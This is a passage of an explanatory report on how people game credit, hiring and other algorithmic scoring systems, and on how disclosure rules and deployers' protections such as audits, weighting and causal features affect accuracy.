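A cardholder can name someone as an authorised user, who may spend on the account but isn't liable for the debt. The account's full history, including the years before the authorised user joined, then appears on both people's credit reports. US rules require lenders to consider accounts that spouses share, partly because women had struggled to get credit when joint accounts appeared only under their husbands' names. Credit records generally don't show which authorised users are spouses, so FICO's score counted all authorised-user accounts.

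By 2007 companies were selling this benefit to strangers, a practice known as piggybacking. The customer paid to join the account of someone with a good record and got the account's history but no card. The account holder received part of the fee.

*Credit Where None is Due?*, by the Federal Reserve economists Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), estimated how much customers could gain. They took 232,467 real credit records from 2003 and added the same authorised-user account to each. The account had been open for 16 years, with a $15,000 limit and no missed payments. They then recalculated everyone's score with a model that imitates commercial ones. Its scores run from 0 to 100 and give a person's rank, so a quarter of people score 25 or less.

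The extra account raised scores an average of 6.9 points. For people whose oldest account was less than two years old, the average score rose 22.4 points, from 37.9 to 60.3. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers, the riskiest group, moved into a better category. Among subprime borrowers with no more than two accounts of their own, about half did. Piggybacking did much less for people with two or more recent missed payments. Only about 8% of them moved from subprime to the next category. These figures are close to the most anyone could gain, because the economists deliberately chose an unusually good account.

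Lenders complained, and in June 2007 the property news service Inman (2007) reported that Fair Isaac would stop giving points for authorised-user accounts. Several banks then objected that they relied on the FICO score to meet their legal duty to consider spouses' credit, according to American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update*. In July 2008, Fair Isaac (2008) announced that it would count the accounts, using new technology to reduce the effect of tampering. It estimated that more than 50 million Americans were legitimate authorised users, but it didn't explain how the technology would distinguish them from strangers who paid to be added.

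Some other scoring models ignored these accounts. Avery and colleagues tested the effect of this by rebuilding their own model without the accounts. A standard measure of how well the model separated good borrowers from bad ones fell only from 57.1 to 57.0. The drop was larger for people with few accounts or short histories. A shared account can be informative about such people because couples and families often depend on each other's money. Genuine shared accounts were therefore most useful to lenders in judging the same borrowers who could gain most from a rented account.

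However, the credit records in this test date from before the rental companies appeared, so they show how useful authorised-user accounts were when few people had a reason to game them. If renting had become common, ignoring the accounts might not have reduced accuracy, and might even have improved it.

### Showing borrowers their own score

The main evidence that disclosure can produce improvement comes from *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019). The researchers worked with Sallie Mae, an American student-loan company, and studied 406,994 of its borrowers, who were 25 years old on average. From June 2015, all the borrowers could log in to the company's website and see their FICO score, along with two main reasons for it. The company randomly chose about 90% of them to receive quarterly emails saying that their score was available.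 The emails didn't include the score.

In the first year, 21.4% of the borrowers who received emails looked at their score, compared with 12.3% of those who received none. At the end of that year, 17.5% of the group without emails had recently been at least 30 days late on a payment. The emails reduced that share by 0.7 percentage points, or about 4%. They also raised the average FICO score by 0.7 points, from a base of 676.

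These effects are small partly because most people never looked. Homonoff and colleagues also estimated the effect on borrowers who looked only because of the emails. By their estimate, the emails made 8.1% of borrowers look who otherwise wouldn't have. If those people account for the whole fall in late payments, the effect on them is roughly:

0.7 ÷ 0.081 ≈ 9 percentage points

The same method shows that their FICO scores rose by 8.2 points. Both figures depend on the assumption that the emails worked only by getting people to look at their scores. But 48% of the borrowers opened at least one email, and a message from a lender may remind people to pay even if they never log in. Extra text about the consequences of a low score, or about what other borrowers were doing, made no significant difference, which makes it less likely that the wording mattered but doesn't rule out that the emails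 acted as reminders. The 0.7-point fall in late payments doesn't depend on this assumption, so it is the safer figure.

Borrowers with scores between 600 and 638 benefited most. Their late payments fell by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.4 points for everyone else. People with lower scores did not improve as much, perhaps because more of them were already 90 days or more behind.

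The effect on late payments was strongest after 12 to 15 months and was no longer statistically significant after two years, although the gain in scores largely lasted. In a separate group, the emails stopped after three quarters. A year later, these borrowers looked at their scores less often than those who still received emails, but their late payments and scores were not significantly different. This may be because people made a single lasting change, such as setting up automatic payments.

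Borrowers seem to have learned about their own scores rather than about what raises a score. In a survey of 3,511 borrowers, those who had received emails were 3.4 percentage points less likely to overestimate their score. They were no better at identifying which behaviours help or hurt a score, because nearly everyone already knew. Fewer than 1% of borrowers answered the survey, and those who did had higher scores than the rest, so other borrowers may have known less.

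Every borrower in this experiment already had a score, and the emails encouraged some of them to find out what it was. The experiment therefore tests the effect of encouraging people to check their score, which is different from source disclosure or rule disclosure. Telling people that an AI will judge them, without telling them how they are doing, may not have the same benefit.

Fewer late payments are a real improvement for a lender. There was also little sign of gaming. Paying early to lower a reported balance would have reduced the share of available credit that borrowers used, but the emails had no significant effect on that share. However, the researchers saw only credit records. Some borrowers may have paid the debts that count towards their score by using up savings or neglecting bills that don't count.

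### Germany's published formula

SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people in Germany, nearly the whole adult population, and for many years it kept its formulas secret. In 2018 two non-profit groups, AlgorithmWatch and Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, tried to reconstruct one through a project called OpenSCHUFA by asking people to donate copies of their SCHUFA records. Thousands did, but they were not a representative sample, and the project did not recover the formula.

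SCHUFA later published a simpler score, which launched on 17 March 2026, according to BIIA, an association of business-information companies. PwC Legal explains that the new score uses twelve criteria instead of about 250 data points. Each criterion is worth a certain number of points, and the total falls between 100 and 999. SCHUFA says that people can calculate their score from their own data without statistical expertise. The table shows five of the criteria, which together account for 630 of the 999 points.

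| Criterion | Maximum points | How to get them |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 264 | Have none on record |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 117 | Have none |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 99 | Have no more than one |
| Age of oldest credit card | 81 | Keep it for 15 years |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 69 | Keep it for 20 years |

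A German borrower can therefore work out how many points a choice will take off her score, while an American who has only FICO's five percentages can't. If the German borrower defaults on a payment and then settles the debt, she gets 100 points for that criterion instead of 264.

The ages of accounts are hard to game, because the main way to get an older credit card is to wait, but people also can't improve them by behaving better. A 22-year-old can't have held a credit card for 15 years, however reliably he pays. Inquiries are much easier to change, since people can avoid many of them by making fewer applications. The two inquiry criteria make up about a fifth of the total. SCHUFA says that inquiries had twice that weight in its score for banks, and that it reduced the weight because people now shop online and use comparison websites more. Several inquiries within 28 days now count as one.

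SCHUFA's staff have said that the simpler score would be about as accurate as the old ones. heise online's *NextGen Scoring*, written while the company was still planning the score, reports how Andre Muhle, who leads SCHUFA's work on decision strategies, explained this. Newer data improved the predictions, but removing features that were hard to explain, such as the number of credit cards, made them worse again. Under the old system, taking out one card could affect six interacting factors, which SCHUFA wanted to reduce to two or three. It also kept logistic regression, an ordinary statistical method, because it thought a complex AI model would be too hard to explain.

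Muhle's comparison can't show how accurate the score will be now that people know the formula, because it used data from before they knew it. In the simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, the rules that best fitted past data did badly once people responded to them. Results from real lending will take time, because by early December 2026 borrowers assessed with the new score had had less than nine months in which to default.

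The evidence on behaviour is also thin. BIIA reports that more than 900,000 new users registered with SCHUFA and its partner service bonify in the first five weeks, which shows interest but not a change in behaviour. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), describes complaints from March to May 2026. Some people said they felt forced to consider their score before switching providers or signing contracts. One argued that changing banks to avoid account fees should not count against customers. Another couldn't correct the age of his address without paying for an official certificate. The federation selected these cases because they were striking, so they don't show how common such problems are.

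A customer who stays with an expensive bank to protect her score is gaming it, because staying makes her no more likely to repay a loan. She also pays higher fees, a small example of the social burden that Milli and colleagues describe. Some people may be giving up savings without protecting their scores. Under that criterion, one inquiry from outside banking doesn't lower the score, so a customer could change her phone provider once a year without losing points.

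She may also be improving a score that her lender doesn't use. SCHUFA says about a quarter of the companies that used its older industry scores have adopted the new one, and it expects about half to do so by the end of 2026. Hesse's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that journalists from the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung found that SCHUFA still offers other, sometimes more complex scores, including one for mortgages. SCHUFA rejects the charge that it is less transparent than it claims, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026).

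### Lenders that use phone or bank-account data

Some lenders score people on how they use their phones or on the payments in and out of their bank accounts, often because the applicants have little credit history. Borrowers usually know much less about these scores than about FICO scores. Most people can guess that late payments hurt a score, but few could say whether a lender prefers applicants who send many texts, and participants in the Kenya experiment mostly guessed wrong.

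Outside of experiments, the evidence that borrowers adapt to these lenders is mostly anecdotal. The case of the Kenyan fraudster with 30 SIM cards shows what a determined criminal can do, but not how ordinary people behave when they need a small loan.

An ordinary borrower could try some obvious ways to game a score based on bank-account data. She could borrow money from a relative for a few days to raise her balance, or move the same money in and out to make the account look more active. A lender that looks at months of wages and rent payments would be harder to fool than one that looks at last week's balance. Lenders have the records that would show how often people try this, but publishing them could teach other borrowers what works.

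## Can a scoring rule be kept secret, and does secrecy help?

A deployer can keep its scoring rule secret, although every acceptance and refusal gives people a clue about it. Secrecy makes gaming harder, but in several mathematical models a rule that people partly know leads to worse decisions than one they can read. The law also increasingly requires deployers to explain their decisions.

### The case for secrecy

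A scoring rule is harder to exploit when people don't know what it is. Participants in the Kenya experiment who couldn't see the rule mostly changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. Cofone and Strandburg point out that using many variables makes gaming harder still, because an applicant has to work out which combination of changes would help her and then make them all.

A deployer can also change its system after people learn to game it. Cofone and Strandburg cite research by Möhlmann and colleagues on Uber drivers, who used online forums to coordinate ways of gaming the platform. Uber identified some of the loopholes and kept updating its system to close them.

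Secrecy can spare honest people effort too. In the earlier loan example, the lender wanted applicants above 6 but set its cutoff at 8 to allow for gaming. If secrecy stopped everyone from responding to the rule, the lender could set the cutoff at 6, and reliable applicants would pass without any extra effort. But people who can't see a rule still respond to what they think it is.

### When applicants have to guess

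In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme and colleagues measure what a deployer loses when people respond to a guess. They call this the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error when people respond to their guess − error when they respond to the real rule

Suppose the lender sets its cutoff at 8, expecting everyone above 6 to move up to it, but keeps the number secret. Applicants look at past decisions and conclude that the cutoff is 7.9. Everyone between 6 and 7.9 moves up to 7.9, and the lender refuses them all. Those between 7.9 and 8 think they have already passed, so they do nothing and are refused too. Because of an error of 0.1, every reliable applicant below 8 is denied a loan.

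If people had guessed 8.1 instead, only those between 6 and 6.1 would have given up. Guessing slightly too low does far more damage because people move just far enough to reach the cutoff they imagine, so those who move end up just short of the real one.

Ghalme and colleagues simulated a secret scoring rule with an artificial population. When each person had seen only a few past decisions, hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points. After about 100 decisions, people guessed the rule almost perfectly, but hiding it still raised the error rate by about 30 points.

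They then used 20,222 loan records from Prosper, an American lending platform, and simulated how applicants would change features such as their use of available credit. Hiding the rule lowered accuracy by about 9 points when applicants had few examples to learn from, and by about 4 points even when each had seen 4,096. With few examples, the lender refused roughly half of the creditworthy applicants it would have accepted if they had known the rule.

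Prosper's records include a social network, so the researchers also simulated applicants who learned only from people they were connected to. In the simulation, one woman would have got a loan if she had left her application unchanged. Nearly everyone she could learn from had been refused, so she formed a wrong idea of the rule, changed her details and was refused too. People with more connections tended to guess the rule more accurately, so a secret rule can favour the well connected.

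The lender in these simulations set a strict cutoff assuming applicants would know it, and then hid it from them. Ghalme and colleagues show that a lender could plan successfully if it knew how applicants would guess the rule, but it rarely does. They also found cases where hiding the rule reduced errors. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against combining secrecy with a strict cutoff than against secrecy in general.

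### Changing the rule before people learn it

A deployer might hope to keep its rule secret by replacing it whenever people begin to work it out. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied a deployer that is still learning which rule works best. In their model, people can't see the current rule but know the earlier ones, as students may know last year's admission cutoffs. They respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule's weight is a fraction, *γ*, of the next rule's.

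In the worst case, this deployer makes many times more mistakes than one that publishes each rule. One cause is people's memory, which can multiply the mistakes by:

1/(1 − *γ*)

That is 2 when *γ* is 0.5 and 10 when *γ* is 0.9. At 0.9, the latest rule makes up about a tenth of the average, so people respond mostly to rules the deployer has already dropped.

The other cause is that guessing makes applicants harder to tell apart. An applicant who can see that she will fail whatever she does has no reason to change her features, so the deployer sees her real ones. If she has to guess, she may change them for no benefit and end up looking like several other kinds of applicant. When the deployer misjudges her, it can't tell which kind she was, so it learns less from the mistake.

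These are worst cases, and they assume that a perfect rule exists. A deployer that had already found that rule could keep using it without making mistakes, whether or not it was secret. In this model, secrecy can lead to more mistakes while the rule is still changing, which is a problem for anyone who changes the rule often to protect it.

### Announcing a random choice

*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) shows that a deployer that makes a random choice can do better by revealing it before people respond. This is possible because most applicants want a good result for themselves rather than for the deployer to fail, and a qualified loan applicant wants the same result as the lender. Smugglers do want an airport's search to fail, so announcing which passengers will be searched would only help them.

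Suppose a lender doesn't know which of several rules is best, so it accepts everyone on one day in 100, chosen at random. If it announces in advance which day it is, that day's applicants have no reason to make their accounts look better. The lender sees their unaltered features, later learns who repaid, and can check how well each rule would have done. If it keeps the day secret, applicants know only that they have a 1% chance of automatic acceptance, so they still prepare to be judged by a rule, and the lender doesn't get unaltered data.

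Ahmadi and colleagues proved that if a deployer reveals its chosen rule before people respond, its accuracy can get ever closer to that of the best single rule. With their main method, the deployer's extra mistakes per decision, compared with the best rule, fall roughly tenfold when the number of decisions rises a thousandfold. If people have to respond before the deployer chooses, it may keep making several times as many mistakes as the best rule, however long it learns.

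In the researchers' model, an adversary picks which applicants turn up. The deployer hides its random choice from the adversary and reveals it only to the applicant, once she has arrived. A real lender would find it hard to tell applicants without the adversary finding out. It would also lose money on bad borrowers on days when it accepted everyone, and people might wait for such a day to apply.

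### When publishing the rule pays

Gaming can even benefit the deployer. In *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) modelled an employer that wants to hire talented people but can't observe talent directly. It can observe a causal feature, which makes people better at the job, and a correlational feature, which only tends to go with talent.

Suppose the causal feature is a training course and the correlational one is a subscription to a trade magazine. While the rule is secret, skilled applicants are more likely to subscribe, so the employer can hire mostly skilled people by checking subscriptions. Once the employer publishes the rule, everyone subscribes, so it can no longer use subscriptions to identify skilled applicants and has to rely on the course instead. If the job is worth 5 to an applicant, and the course takes time and effort worth 3 to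 a skilled person but 6 to a less skilled one, only skilled people will take it.

The employer now hires only skilled people, and they are better trained. Many of them would have got the job under the secret rule without spending anything, so those people are worse off by 3.

Wang, Huang and colleagues found that publishing the rule helps the employer under a broad set of conditions, even when the correlational feature provides most of the predictive power and is very easy to change, but does not always help applicants. This reverses the usual argument, in which applicants demand transparency and companies resist it. But in the example, the result depends on the course being harder for less skilled people. If the effort required were 3 for everyone, they would all take the course, and the employer would have better-trained applicants but no way to tell who was talented.

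### Telling people part of the rule

A deployer can also reveal part of its rule and hide the rest. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, studied a deployer that truthfully announces several possible rules and privately chooses one. Their example is an employer that says its coding interview will cover either problem-solving or the basics of algorithms, but doesn't say which.

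Suppose the job is worth 2 units to an applicant, and learning either of two test topics takes 1.5 units of effort. If the employer names the topic in advance, an applicant who knows neither can learn it and pass. If either topic might come up, she has to learn both to be sure of passing. That takes 3 units of effort, which is more than the job is worth to her, so she gives up. An applicant who already knows both topics passes without any effort.

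People in this model assume the worst, so they prepare only if they can be sure of passing. An applicant who knows one topic would therefore spend 1.5 on learning the other. A real applicant might prefer to gamble, because doing nothing gives her an even chance of a job worth 2, or 1 on average, while learning the second topic leaves her with only 0.5. The employer would then reject half of these applicants by chance.

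Hikri and Rosenfeld found that the best policy generally lies between full disclosure and full secrecy. In some cases, disclosing a well-chosen set of possible rules makes decisions more accurate than they would be if nobody changed their behaviour. However, adding rules to a set can raise, but never lower, what qualified people must spend to be certain of passing. The model therefore includes a regulator that limits how vague the deployer can be.

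*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) also considers a deployer that gives everyone the same partial information. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes how a careful release can give qualified people enough information to pass without giving unqualified people enough to game the rule.

Lenders can also tell people their chances without explaining the rule. Wang (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Economics*, modelled two competing lenders that could show borrowers their odds of approval before they applied. Borrowers did best when both lenders showed the odds and worst when neither did. Competition sometimes discouraged lenders from showing them, particularly when their algorithms were accurate. A tool like this saves an applicant from a pointless application, but someone who can repeatedly enter different details could use it to work out the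 rule.

### Gaming as an excuse

All of these models assume the deployer wants to make accurate decisions. Cofone and Strandburg argue that deployers also have reasons to hide bad decisions. They treat deployers, including private companies that make decisions about credit or jobs, as agents who are supposed to act for the public but whose work the public can't easily check. Such an agent can save money by building a poor system and use secrecy to avoid complaints, lawsuits and the cost of fixing it.

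A deployer may exaggerate the danger of gaming if it gains less from disclosure than society does. A benefits agency, for example, has to pay for every claim it approves, so it gains less than society when disclosure helps eligible people correct mistakes. Strandburg told NYU Law's *Inner Workings* that she and Cofone began their 2019 article with a feeling that people sometimes used the gaming argument as an excuse to avoid debating trade secrecy.

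Outsiders can use the four conditions for harmful gaming to test a claim that secrecy is needed to prevent it. New York City officials, for example, don't disclose the full process that assigns pupils to schools, partly because they fear that parents would game it. Assignments depend on priority rules and random lottery numbers. Explaining how the lottery numbers work would not help a parent get a better one, because she can't change a random number. Knowing her own number might affect which schools she lists, though. To justify the secrecy, officials would need to show that some other part of the process is open to gaming.

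Cofone and Strandburg propose using a system's error rates to decide how much its deployer may hide:

- An accurate system is usually hard to game, because it measures something close to what matters. The deployer should normally disclose it.
- A poor system has little accuracy to lose, and the public needs to know how bad it is, so disclosure is almost always right.
- A moderately accurate system is the hardest case. Here they accept that a secret, gameable rule is sometimes the best that society can do, because a better one would be too difficult or expensive to build.

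The Kenya experiment gives some support to the point about poor systems, because its weak income rule lost little accuracy when people could see it.

They would also give different information to different audiences. The public would get error rates, results for each social group, and information about the training data. Independent auditors or an expert agency could examine the features, weights and code. In a lawsuit, a judge could let the other side's experts see the details under a confidentiality order. Disclosure could also happen in stages. The deployer would have to reveal more if, for example, the first figures showed a large gap between groups that it couldn't justify.

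Disclosing the most gameable details only to auditors would keep them from applicants, but applicants would then have to trust the auditors. An auditor who depends on the deployer for work may be too lenient. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge this and suggest paying attention to how auditors are funded.

### The deployer's reply

A deployer could answer that Cofone and Strandburg show a motive for exaggerating but don't show how often it happens. Some gaming is expensive, as the fraudster with 30 SIM cards showed. It can also be hard to predict which features people will manage to change.

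Lenders in particular have trouble producing error rates, because they can't count how many reliable applicants they refused. Cofone and Strandburg reply that a deployer that can't produce error rates has failed a minimum standard, and that it can always report its decisions by social group. This is a good answer to a company that never checked its system, but it is less fair to a lender that has tried and can offer only an estimate. Cofone and Strandburg would accept estimates, though, if the lender explained how it made them.

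Deployers have other reasons for secrecy. Carnegie Mellon University, where several of the researchers worked, noted that the study of causal and correlational features did not consider privacy or competition. A rival could copy a published model without paying to develop it. Cofone and Strandburg argue that patents or a limited period of secrecy could protect the investment. They add that trade secrets normally last only until competitors work them out, but competitors can rarely work out a scoring system because they see few of its decisions and lack the data behind it.

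### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as refusing credit. A company may make them only in certain cases, for instance where a contract requires them or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can ask for a human to step in and can contest the result. The company must also tell people that it makes such decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

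Credit agencies used to argue that these duties fell on the lender, since the agency only supplied a number. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in a case about SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other company relies heavily on it. Otherwise the agency could have said it made no decision, and the lender could have said it didn't know how the score worked.

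In a February 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court explained what people can ask for. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court said she was entitled to an explanation of how the company had actually used her data to reach the result. Sending her a complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

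That is close to a counterfactual explanation, and it gives a refused applicant something to act on without revealing the whole rule. But if many applicants compared their answers, they could gradually reconstruct it. The court also ruled that a company can't refuse to explain simply by claiming a trade secret. The company must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Cofone and Strandburg, who cite the ruling, propose similar intermediaries.

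In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the GDPR's restrictions on fully automated decisions. The change would clarify that a company can rely on such a decision for a contract even if a human could have made the decision.

The EU's AI Act goes further by also covering systems that only assist a human. It classes most credit scoring and hiring systems as high-risk. Deployers must tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them, and people can ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring. A separate duty to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI kept its August 2026 date, so it already covers AI interviewers.

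### What American law requires

The United States has no general equivalent, so an applicant's rights depend on what she is applying for and where she lives.

| Rule | What people must be told | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal credit law | The main reasons for a refusal | In force |
| New York City, hiring | That the employer uses an automated tool, and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses | Enforced since July 2023 |
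| Illinois, video interviews | That AI will assess the interview, how it works and what general characteristics it considers | In force since 2020 |
| Illinois, employment | That the employer uses AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California, privacy rules | That a business uses automated technology for an important decision, and how it works | Compliance due by 1 January 2027 |
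| Colorado | That an automated system is involved in an important decision, with an explanation if the result is unfavourable | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

Federal credit law has required lenders to give reasons for refusals since long before modern AI. A lender must name the specific factors that counted against the applicant, such as too many recent applications. If it used a credit score, it must also give her the score and the main factors that lowered it, usually no more than four. It doesn't have to say that an AI was involved, so a refused applicant can learn part of the rule without knowing that a machine applied it. In Illinois, by contrast, a job applicant may learn that an AI will assess her but not what criteria it will use.

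Colorado's 2024 law would have required deployers to inform people and to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that focuses on notices, explanations and human review. California's rules let businesses leave trade secrets out of their explanations, so a company there can still invoke trade secrecy, an argument the EU court restricted. The California rules also apply only where technology replaces or nearly replaces human judgment.

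In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state's law, but the threat of a lawsuit may make other states hesitate.

### Do deployers comply?

The best evidence is about New York City's law, and it is discouraging. The law requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit and to notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices.

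The missing documents don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer whose recruiters make the final decision can conclude that it has nothing to publish. Candidates can't tell whether an employer has no such tool, has one that the law doesn't cover, or is ignoring the law, and many will suspect an AI anyway.

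The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in about two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Relying on complaints is unlikely to work well here, since a candidate who never received a notice may not know there is anything to complain about.

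European companies often send people explanations under the GDPR, but a 2024 study by Wulf and Seizov, cited by Cofone and Strandburg, found that these are often vague, incomplete or impossible to act on. The study's title quotes one company's reply: "Please understand we cannot provide further information."

American lenders routinely give rejected applicants reasons for the decision, but the reasons may be wrong. A complex model doesn't produce a list of reasons, so the lender needs a second method to identify the factors that mattered most. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, reported that its examiners had told some lenders to test whether those methods were accurate. An applicant who receives the wrong reason may spend months paying down a card balance that had little to do with her rejection.

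## How can a system stay accurate when people know about it and adapt?

Deployers can protect a system's accuracy when they choose what to measure, check what people report, test and explain the system, and handle complaints. Each protection has drawbacks, often for honest applicants. Researchers have tested some of these protections on people, particularly human review, but support for many others comes from theory and simulation.

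### Rewarding the right effort

People who know about a rule tend to put their effort into whatever raises their score most easily. Kleinberg and Raghavan, in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked when a rule can make honest effort the best choice. In their main example, a teacher grades students on a test and homework. Students can study, which raises both grades, or cheat on the test and copy the homework from the internet.

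Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework mark, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each. The table shows how much each hour adds to the final grade.

| | Test counts for 80% of the grade | Test counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on the test | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Copying homework | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Studying | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A student who cares only about her grade cheats in the first case and studies in the second. Studying is the best choice whenever the test counts for between one-third and two-thirds of the grade. But if an hour of studying added only 1 point to each mark, either cheating or copying would add more to the grade, whatever the weights. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that whenever some rule that rewards higher marks can get students to study, a weighted sum of the marks can too.

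An employer can apply this by combining a coding test, a work sample and an interview. Real skill helps with all three, while memorised answers may help with only one. The method assumes that the employer knows how much each kind of effort raises applicants' scores and that applicants respond well to the weights. In the college study by Ebrahimi and colleagues, only 1 of 24 people did so with four unequal weights. Suitable weights can also be hard to compute, even when people fully know the rule, according to *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025).

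Employers can also collect new measurements that are harder to fake than a résumé. Irlenbusch describes a 2025 field experiment by Dargnies and colleagues in which an AI's hiring predictions improved when it had direct measures of applicants' behaviour and cognitive skills. The drawbacks are that applications take longer and employers hold more personal data.

Some features discourage behaviour that society wants. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's concern about tools that predict the risk of child neglect. If such a tool counts a family's use of food stamps or public housing, parents may avoid help they need.

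### Causes and consequences

When people adapt to a rule, they improve only if the behaviour it rewards helps cause the quality it is meant to predict. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing teaches people to program, applicants who respond to the rule become better programmers. But if skilled programmers simply enjoy contributing, the extra contributions raise applicants' scores without improving their skill.

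Past data can't easily show whether contributing builds skill, because skilled people would contribute more either way. The company could, for example, pay a random group to contribute and test everyone's skill a year later, but few employers would run such an experiment for every feature. Miller and colleagues proved that any method for reliably designing rules that produce improvement could also be used to work out which features are causes, so there is no general shortcut.

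A feature's value can also rise for different reasons. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) argues that labelling a visible feature "causal" is sometimes meaningless, because people change it through other things the deployer doesn't see. For instance, a higher exam mark may come from studying or from cheating.

Predicting a quality only from its causes can be less accurate, because its effects are often better evidence of who has it. A programming course may improve someone's skill, but the programs she has written are better evidence that she learned something. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) cites work by Hardt and Kim in which models that used only causal variables were less accurate, although the paper's own method, which favours causes, lost little accuracy. Models restricted to causes can be more accurate when conditions change.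 In a hypothetical lung-cancer example in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023), such a model did worse on familiar data but better on data with different patterns. Telling people that an AI is deciding may change the patterns in a similar way.

A deployer doesn't have to exclude every consequence, however. Miller and colleagues show that a rule based only on a consequence can still lead people to improve if the easiest way to change that consequence is to change its cause. For example, a score on a supervised coding test is a result of skill, but most people can raise it only by learning to program better.

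### Checking what people report

If a useful feature is easy to fake, a deployer can check it instead of dropping it. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, studied agencies that base decisions partly on what people say about themselves, such as whether they have a history of drug use. An agency that never checks these answers can remove the incentive to lie only by ignoring them, but checks can remove that incentive while letting the agency keep using the answers.

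Suppose a loan is worth €1,000 to an applicant who would not qualify if she told the truth. The lender checks a share *q* of applications, and anyone it catches lying loses the loan and pays a penalty *F*. On average, lying gains her:

(1 − *q*) × 1,000 − *qF*

This is zero or less when:

*q* ≥ 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + *F*)

The lender has to check 20% of applications if the penalty is €4,000, 10% if it is €9,000, and all of them if there is no penalty. These rates assume that a check always uncovers a lie. If checks uncover only half of the lies, the lender has to check twice as many applications.

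When a lender's decision depends on a cutoff, the best policy is to check at the same rate everyone who could have gained by lying. If the lender checked one kind of claim less often, liars would switch to that claim. The lender can skip applicants whose official records qualify them regardless of what they say.

Checks can also lead people to improve instead of gaming the system. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who can earn a credential, inflate her income or invent some assets. Acceptance is worth 1 to her. If she is caught, she loses the loan and receives a penalty of 1, for a total loss of 2. The table adds the risk of getting caught to the effort each option takes.

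| | Effort | Total cost if lender catches 5% of fakes | Total cost if lender catches 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Inflate income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Invent assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The applicant invents assets when the lender catches 5% of invented assets, but earns the credential when it catches 40%. Catching 20% would be enough to make inventing assets no easier than earning the credential. But if the lender checked only assets more often and still caught just 5% of inflated incomes, she would inflate her income instead. And if the credential took more effort than the loan was worth, stricter checks would make her give up rather than improve.

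Checking more than necessary harms honest people. Suppose 1% of checks wrongly find that an honest applicant lied. Among 10,000 honest applicants, checking 20% leads to 20 false accusations and checking 40% leads to 40, even though checking 20% is enough to deter lying. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that a deployer should do the least checking that removes the benefit of faking.

They also find that a company would choose fewer checks and harsher penalties than society should. The company pays for each check but doesn't suffer when it penalises an innocent person, while society should also count the great harm that a very large penalty does to anyone wrongly accused.

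Their results come from theory and simulation, and real people may not weigh the odds so carefully. In *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2023) sent letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms in a field experiment with a tax authority. Information about audits made firms pay more tax, but not in the way a standard cost-benefit calculation predicts. The researchers suggest that the letters frightened firms, which then largely ignored the actual odds. A lender may therefore deter some lying just by announcing that it checks, though this may also frighten honest applicants.

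### Testing with people who know

A model trained on people who didn't know about the scoring may fit poorly once applicants know. For example, applicants who expect an AI to assess them describe themselves as more analytical, so if an employer tested its questionnaire without mentioning an AI, applicants who know about the AI would answer it differently. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) points out that training has to account both for people changing their features in response to the rule and for some of those changes also altering the outcome that the rule predicts.

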